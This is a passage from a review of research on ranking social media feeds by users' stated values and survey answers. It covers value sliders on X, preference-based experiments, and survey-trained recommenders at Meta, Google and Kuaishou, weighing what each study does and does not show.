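| More than one slider | X's order | 61.5% | 23% |
| One slider | Random order | 71.1% | 42% |
| Up to 19 sliders | Random order | 69.4% | 39% |

Recognition dropped when people moved a second slider, but moving more than two made little further difference. The drop is less certain than it looks in the table, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had planned to test for a steady decline with each extra slider, and that trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). They compared one slider with several only after looking at the results (p = 0.02). A drop is still plausible, because several values can pull a feed in different directions. People may also fail to recognise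 their own feed because they often disagree about which values a post expresses, as Epstein and colleagues found.

The check with shuffled posts makes it unlikely that participants succeeded only by spotting X's familiar ranking, but they could have used another shortcut. Ranking by values strengthened every value in the feed, on average, because it favoured posts that expressed some value over posts that expressed none. A participant could therefore choose whichever feed looked more earnest and often be right, even if it didn't match their own priorities. Comparing each person's value feed with one made for a stranger would test this, but neither experiment did so.

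### A library of 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) offered users of X a library of 78 values rather than 19, even though people may struggle to recognise the effect of two or more sliders. They began with 145 values from six sources, including classic theories in psychology and lists made for recommenders and Reddit communities. They dropped any that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to appear in the same posts. Their browser extension reorders the feed as people use it, about 70 posts at a time.

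Ten of the 12 people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed preferred the full library of values to a list from just one source. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full library set a weight for 49% of the values on average, or about 38 each. Results from Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people would find it hard to recognise a feed with so many settings, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test this. Their experiment also recorded only how people used the controls, not whether they were happier with the resulting feed than with their ordinary one.

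Many of the popular choices, such as promoting useful, wise and cheerful posts and demoting spam, were things almost anyone would want. A platform could do these for everybody without knowing their values. The case for personal settings comes from the less popular choices. Of the values, 61.5% were each used by fewer than half of the participants, and some of these may matter a lot to a few people.

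### What recognition and low correlation leave open

Recognition shows that the controls have an effect users can see, which is a reasonable first requirement. But someone can correctly identify a feed full of posts about caring and still find it tedious. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not ask participants which feed they would rather use or whether they felt better after reading it, and each person took part in a single session.

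For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, they also compared the order of posts in the value feeds with X's order. Across 188 feeds, Kendall's tau averaged 0.06, so the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs of posts, ignoring ties. They conclude that current ranking algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

That conclusion is too strong if it implies that people dislike X's feed. Any ordering unrelated to people's values, such as a random shuffle, would also have a tau of about zero. If their values consistently favoured the posts that X ranked lowest, tau would be negative. The correlation also covers only the order of posts within X's own shortlist. And the sliders leave out much of what people enjoy in a feed, such as jokes, favourite topics and news from friends, and X's predictions may capture some of this.

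In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the user followed. Users read all the tweets in a random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. They rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets chosen by the engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets among the most recent ones.

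So these users did not dislike the engagement feed as a whole, but its advantage was very small for a system that Twitter built to choose tweets people would respond to. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24).

### Readers who clicked less but felt better off

An earlier experiment on news articles measured benefit as well as clicks. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) distinguished what people actually want to read from what they would ideally want to read. They asked 898 people to rate 52 articles both ways and trained models to predict each kind of rating.

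In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of 42 articles now or save it for later. Each then received a recommendation from a set of ten other articles. Some people were recommended the article that the models predicted they would actually most want to read, others the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. The figures in the table are averages on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

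| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Recommending reading that matched people's ideals reduced clicks by almost a quarter and made reading less enjoyable, but people felt better off. They also said they would pay slightly more, although nobody had to pay. Khambatta and colleagues had registered 11 predictions in advance, and the results supported ten.

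Everyone in the experiment had to read the recommended article, even if they hadn't chosen it. This made the comparison fair, but on a real site people benefit only from what they open. We can make a rough estimate of that benefit by counting the bottom of the scale as no benefit and assuming that the averages also apply to people who chose to read. Each ideal recommendation then yields 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points of feeling better off, and each actual one yields 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14. The larger benefit per reader barely makes up for the smaller share of people who read the article. For time well spent, the actual recommendation scores higher, by 1.49 to 1.30. A platform that wanted to help people would have to predict which worthwhile articles they would open, much as Anwar and colleagues argue.

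The set of articles probably also made the effects larger than they would be in an ordinary feed, because Khambatta and colleagues chose the ten articles partly for the large differences between people's actual and ideal ratings of them. The articles included tips on personal finance, which the ideal model favoured, and a story about a paternity scandal, which the actual model favoured.

Knowing individual readers also added little to the benefit. In the data used to build the models, people gave the article that the model picked for them an average ideal rating of 68.3 out of 100. If everyone had received the single article with the highest average ideal rating, the figure would have been 65.1.

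### Field experiments in 2026

Two studies published in 2026 followed people in ordinary use and measured their behaviour and opinions. The first, *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), followed 15 users of YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, for ten days. Users could ask for more of some content, such as scientific fun facts, or less of other content, such as video games. The Compass system asked brief questions about particular videos as people watched and suggested new preferences. It then added and removed videos and simulated viewing so that YouTube's own recommender would adapt. A comparison group had to state their preferences and start each update themselves.

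Videos that people wanted to see made up 49% of the feed and 59% of viewing time with Compass, compared with 20% and 21% without it. People therefore watched what they had asked for once it was available. However, Compass bases some of its suggestions on what people watch, which would by itself bring their stated wishes closer to their behaviour. Compass users also rated their time as better spent, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 15 people are too few to tell whether it is real.

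In the second and far larger study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants received either the ordinary ranking or one of five alternatives. These promoted constructive posts, added reliable news, or showed political posts likely to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about either party. The changes affected only feeds viewed in desktop browsers.

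On average, the alternatives reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, and increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. They narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. However, people reported slightly worse recent experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations.

The increase on X suggests that its ordinary ranking did not make the best possible trade-off between time spent and social benefit. But users did not choose the goals of these rankings, so the experiment did not test whether serving people's own wishes helps them. It still shows why researchers need to measure people's opinions separately from engagement and social benefit. The fall in reported experience came mainly from two of the alternatives, adding news and challenging stereotypes. Stray and colleagues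 suspect that some people found this content unpleasant or missed the posts it replaced. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones also reduced hostility between the parties, without a significant fall in reported experience.

### Whether stated wishes deserve this much weight

When people say what they want from a feed, they may describe the reader they would like to be. The participants who received their ideal article enjoyed it less, and most of them declined it even though the alternative was a random article from the same set. Their later ratings could have the same problem, because someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance may also think they ought to feel better for it. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to look good by asking people to build a feed for an imaginary person, but people may choose more high-minded content when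 someone else has to read it.

Asking about particular items is probably a better remedy. In the study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter users said whether they wanted more like each tweet just after reading it, so they were judging something specific and not an ideal. Viewing time in Compass is some further evidence that people don't just ignore what they request. People's wishes can also be worth serving before they show up in behaviour, since there would be no need to ask about them if they always matched what people already did.

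Another worry is that people will ask for a feed that flatters their politics. To examine this, Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility between political groups than the engagement feed, and more happiness. But its tweets were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

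This side effect may be avoidable. Each person could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. It followed people's answers just as closely, because the change affected only tweets they had rated equally. The pool of tweets was also small, and engagement ranking had chosen half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include. In the much smaller study by Kim and colleagues, the feeds that people built exposed them to the other political side about as much as the engagement feed did.

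Any remaining conflict is between the user's wishes and a social goal. If someone asks for fewer posts from the other party, a feed that shows fewer matches their request, whatever the effect on public debate. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far people can turn a value up or down, for example to the range that most other users choose. Such limits might protect a shared debate but would make the feed less aligned with some users' values.

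What users say they want can also depend on how a system asks. People in the Alexandria experiment gave equality an average weight of 0.50 when they had a single list of values, but only 0.07 when they had the full library. Kolluri and colleagues think that people with more options chose more precise ones, such as tolerance or compassion. If so, they may have cared about equality just as much, and a low weight is poor evidence that someone doesn't value equality. Answers can also depend on the platform. One person in a study by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues valued nature but gave it a lower weight on X, because they expected other users to amplify the worst of any discussion about it.

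Careful questions help people work out what they want, as Popowski and colleagues found when they interviewed people about Bluesky feeds. But the people they interviewed also rated all of their feeds lower, perhaps because the questions had raised their standards. Preferences also change, so a platform that asks only once will soon be ranking by preferences that some users no longer hold. Few people return to a settings page to update them. Over ten days, Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people who had to remember to do it themselves.

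## Platforms that train on what users say about their recommendations

Large platforms rarely ask people about their values, but several ask a small sample of users about individual videos or posts. They then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and use its predictions to help rank recommendations. In the trials companies have published, this usually raised both satisfaction and engagement, mostly by about 1% or less. The trials are too short to show whether people are better off in the long run, and companies choose which ones to publish.

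### From a few answers to a score for every video

These platforms begin with a one-question survey. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking users of Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers at Kuaishou asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" and included an "uncertain" option for people who would otherwise have to guess.

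Platforms get few survey answers because frequent surveys annoy people and most people ignore them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most about once every three months.

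The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, so the platform weights the answers. Suppose it sends 10,000 surveys to heavy users and 10,000 to light users. Heavy users return 400, 70% of them favourable, and light users return 100, 40% of them favourable. The raw average is 64% favourable. Weighting each answer by 1 divided by its group's response rate makes the two groups count equally and lowers the average to 55%.

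Real systems estimate each person's chance of replying from many traits. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, used age, region, activity and time on the platform. These estimates can't correct for people who reply mainly when they liked the video, because nobody knows what those who didn't reply thought of it.

Next, the platform trains a model to predict how any user would answer the survey about any video. Meta's model uses the main ranker's predictions, such as the chance of a like, along with some new features. It learns which combinations of behaviour tend to go with a favourable answer. The survey answers therefore help to set the weights on Meta's behavioural predictions, whereas X sets its weights by its own judgement.

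However, the model has few or no answers from any one person, so it relies mostly on other people's answers. If the reader who asked for science lingers over gossip as people who are happy with it do, the model will probably predict that this reader is happy with it too.

The predictions are also rough. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) brought together 18 people from seven platforms and several research institutions for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

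Finally, the platform adds the prediction to the ranking. Bakhshi and colleagues leave a video's score unchanged unless the model is fairly confident. If p is the predicted chance of a favourable answer,

final score = base score + α, if p is above 0.76,

final score = base score − β(0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38.

Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5. A video with a base score of 0.60 and a p of 0.30 drops to 0.56, while one with a base score of 0.55 and a p of 0.80 rises to 0.60 and overtakes it. Bakhshi and colleagues set the upper threshold so that 80% of boosted videos would get favourable answers. They accepted more mistakes for demotions, with a target of 60%, but a video just below the lower threshold loses very little.

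### Trials at Meta, Google and Kuaishou

Before Meta built its survey model, it used rules to infer which videos matched people's interests. It compared both methods with people's survey answers, measuring precision (the share of a method's matches that were right) and recall (the share of all true matches that the method found).

| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
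| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta doesn't report what share of the test videos matched people's interests, but the figures for both methods imply about 39%. Always answering "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. The survey model was clearly more accurate than that, though more than a third of the videos it identified as matches were not.

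The survey model also relies heavily on behavioural predictions, so this result doesn't show that people's behaviour is weak evidence of their interests. Much of the improvement may have come from fitting those predictions to survey answers instead of using fixed rules.

Meta then tested the survey model on more than 10 million users. It used the model's predictions to rank videos and to find more candidates that matched people's interests, which avoids some of the limits of re-ranking. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

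Google researchers had worked on the same problem for several years. Arab News reported that YouTube was already using a large, continuing survey to promote videos that people would find satisfying. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, first presented in 2021, Christakopoulou and colleagues analysed more than two million survey answers from an unnamed platform. People who had watched the same share of a video often rated it quite differently, so viewing time was an incomplete measure of satisfaction.

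The published version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), reports a live test that ran for over a month. The system learns from a reward for each recommendation. Christakopoulou and colleagues multiplied the usual engagement reward by the predicted chance that the person was satisfied, and set the reward to zero if that chance was below 0.75. If each minute of viewing earned one point, a ten-minute view with a predicted satisfaction of 0.70 would earn nothing, while a six-minute view with 0.90 would earn 5.4 points. Multiplying without the cut-off reduced unsatisfying viewing but did not significantly increase satisfying viewing.

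About 98% of people ignored this survey too, and most of those who answered gave high ratings. A model trained on such answers can be right most of the time by predicting that everyone is satisfied with everything. To counter this, the researchers gave unfavourable answers three to five times as much weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to reflect the true proportions of favourable and unfavourable answers.

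At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues worried that billions of clicks would outweigh a few survey answers. They gave the survey its own small set of parameters, which behavioural data could not change, and added a penalty that pushed the main ranker to score satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. They tested this for seven days in two parts of a short-video platform. The table shows the results for one part, alongside those of the other trials.

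| Trial | Length | Survey answers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, interest survey | Not stated | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Engagement +5.2% |
| Christakopoulou and colleagues | Over a month | Five stars +0.5%, one or two stars −1.9% | Likes +0.5%, dismissals −3.0% |
| Li and colleagues | 7 days | Satisfied +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% | Watch time +0.6%, forwards +2.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.03%, "not interested" −2.6% |

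Meta's gain in engagement is about nine times Kuaishou's gain in watch time. Meta doesn't define total engagement or give a margin of error, so it is hard to tell whether its method worked much better or its measure was more sensitive.

Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which is encouraging. As with values, a signal that corrects errors in an engagement ranker can improve both. But the systems limit how far rankings can depart from engagement. Google's reward multiplies engagement by satisfaction, so a video that people hardly watch gets a low reward, however much they like it. Meta gives videos with high predicted interest only a "modest boost", and its *Facebook Video AI system* still describes the order of videos as based on what people are most likely to engage with.

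The Google test may have involved a small trade-off that the results don't show. A separate model estimated that satisfying viewing rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying viewing fell by 0.93%. If those two categories cover all viewing, satisfying viewing had to make up more than about 80% of the total for the total to rise.

### When engagement falls before it rises

Ranking by predicted engagement brings people back. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which people with a roughly chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. A platform that stopped predicting engagement altogether would probably lose many visits.

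The workshop participants generally believed that many kinds of quality signal could increase retention further, even if they reduced engagement at first. A quality signal scores an item the same way for every viewer, for example by how much it resembles clickbait. Several platforms had found that the posts with the most engagement tended to be lower quality, especially on politics and health. The public examples suggest that the effect of a change can reverse over time.

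| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube added watch time to clicks as a goal | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

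These cases show that a test of one or two weeks can give the wrong answer. A platform that judged the Facebook change after a month would have removed the signals for everyone. The cases don't show how often such reversals happen, because they are only a few that became public through company staff or leaked documents.

In 2024, there was less evidence for surveys about individual items. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but others weren't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. The newer trials provide some evidence. Kuaishou's measure of seven-day retention rose by 0.04%, and Bakhshi and colleagues found a 0.03% rise in sessions, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points either way. Both gains are tiny, but they can mean many more visits on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.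 Neither test lasted long enough to detect a reversal like those in the table.

Platforms can also increase retention without asking users anything. Pinterest, a site where people save images for later, trained a recommender to favour items that users were likely to save and come back to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports 0.1% more active users and 0.41% more sessions longer than five minutes. Returning to a saved recipe is probably better evidence of its worth than clicking on it once. Cunningham and colleagues' participants also found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item, were more strongly associated with retention than passive ones.

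Pinterest uses surveys more narrowly, to predict the visual quality of images. According to thenote.app's summary of *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, it trains a model on users' survey ratings to score each image from the image alone. These scores can help a platform avoid ugly or misleading pictures, but they can't reflect differences between users.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

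In 2017 and 2018, Facebook changed several of its recommenders to promote "meaningful social interactions". Stray and colleagues described this in 2021 as an explicit stand-in for well-being, and noted that Facebook had published no results. The stand-in was still a measure of behaviour, such as commenting and sharing.

People comment to argue as well as to congratulate each other. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter which found that people shared posts about their political opponents roughly twice as often as posts about their own side. A ranker that predicts comments and shares accurately will promote some of these posts, even if nobody involved finds the exchange meaningful.

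Internal documents that later became public describe some of the results. In a 2018 test, the change increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. But a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. In other large tests, the effects on users' satisfaction with the feed and on whether it showed people who mattered to them were barely significant or not significant.

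The change may have harmed users' well-being even though the experiment found no difference. Ranking changes usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little for most experiments to detect. Comparing users who have the new ranking with users who have the old one can also miss effects that reach both groups. If publishers write angrier posts because the new ranking rewards them, users with the old ranking will see those posts too.

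By 2021, Facebook had stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares. In a 15-day test in 2020, it also used people's predicted survey answers about whether a post was "worth your time" to rank political content, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%. This benefits public debate but doesn't by itself show that users were more satisfied.

### What a survey answer is worth

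Nearly all the survey questions concern a single item. Li and colleagues distinguish their questionnaire from ones about people's lasting interests or underlying values, and chose to ask about satisfaction because it reflects the immediate experience of a video. A person could be satisfied with every video they watched in an evening and still wish they had spent the evening with friends. The trials therefore provide evidence about stated preferences, but little about what would happen if a platform ranked by Schwartz's values.

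The wording of a question also affects what the system learns. Most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so asking whether a post was "worth your time" hardly separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry.

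Platforms can choose survey questions whose answers agree with something they already want. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial change to its ranking. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. This may be a sensible way to reduce misinformation, but a survey chosen this way is not independent evidence of what users want.

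Retention can influence the choice of question in the same way. Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, each answered by more than 58,000 people across 18 countries: whether a video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They then added each answer to a model that used past behaviour to predict whether the person would come back the next day.

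| Information used | Accuracy in predicting return |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour and other user data | 78.0% |
| Plus whether the video matched interests | 78.2% |
| Plus whether it was worth their time | 78.0% |
| Plus how likely they were to return | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning helped, and it was especially informative about people with little history on the platform. A company that wanted retention would therefore choose it over the other two, but it is the least informative of the three about whether users benefit. Someone who feels unable to stop watching gossip could truthfully answer "very likely", so the question has the same weakness as return visits.

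The other questions may still be useful for ranking. A user's answer about one video may reveal little about whether they will return the next day, but improving hundreds of recommendations could still make them more likely to return. Meta reports that ranking by predicted interest did improve retention. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence covers only the next day and a two-week trial, and does not establish longer-term value to users.

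Later work can also leave the survey out when measuring results. Two papers tried to improve on Kuaishou's survey-trained ranker. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) aimed to correct bias in the satisfaction labels, and *DrEM* (2026) aimed to make ranking less sensitive to prediction errors. Both reported small gains in "user satisfaction metrics" in seven-day live tests. The metrics they list are retention, viewing, and actions such as likes and follows. None are survey answers, so the gains may not mean that users were more satisfied.

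Company trials randomly assign large numbers of people to different versions of a working product, so they can detect effects that a university study would miss. They are good evidence that survey-trained ranking can raise favourable answers without an obvious loss of engagement. But a company has little reason to launch or publish a version that pleased users and greatly reduced watch time, so the published trials probably make the two goals look more compatible than they are. The measured gain in satisfaction includes the roughly 98% of people who ignore the surveys only through a model's predictions.

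### Controls that few people use

Users can often say what they want without waiting for a survey. Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in 2022, and Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reports a "Not Interested" button for Reels. These buttons produce far less data than likes and other interactions, which generate billions of training examples (Meta, 2022).

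Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users used ranking controls, other than following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Meta document that shows how much defaults matter for a feature that hides like counts. When people had to turn the feature on, 0.72% did, but when it was on by default, 35% left it on. One platform found that making a control easier to find could increase its use tenfold.

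People who are unhappy with their feeds may still leave the controls unused. Stray and colleagues note that many users don't know the controls exist, can't tell what they do, or doubt they are worth the effort. People are also poor judges of whether a control works. In one study cited by Stray and colleagues, users were more satisfied when given controls whose effects were random. In another, how varied people thought their news was didn't correlate with how varied it actually was. A platform should therefore check what a control does to the feed as well as ask people whether they like having it.

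Even a few responses can be useful if the platform trains on them. Facebook trained a model to predict when people would dismiss a post, and using it in the ranking raised favourable answers to the "worth your time" question by 3.3%. People who dismissed posts therefore helped improve the feeds of people who didn't. However, people can also affect others' feeds by reporting or dismissing posts to hurt a rival, so some platforms limit how much any one user's signals count.

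In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's controls from the outside, using automated accounts on simulated phones. They trained accounts to receive videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's viewing history to several new accounts to compare the effects of different actions on otherwise identical accounts. They repeated the experiment five times for each topic.

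Marking videos "Not Interested" reduced recommendations on the unwanted topic, usually more than skipping them did, even though the accounts that marked videos had watched each one first. The explicit request seems to have outweighed the viewing. But users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video to find the button, and many may never do so.

The effect of rejecting a topic often didn't last. When accounts stopped rejecting a topic and began watching it again, many of their feeds filled up with it, more often for cooking and fitness than for sports betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, though a change of mind would look the same from the outside. Someone trying to give up betting would probably want an earlier refusal to outweigh a weak moment, while someone who has started cooking again would want TikTok to disregard the refusal. TikTok could ask users whether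 they have changed their minds before it changes their feeds.
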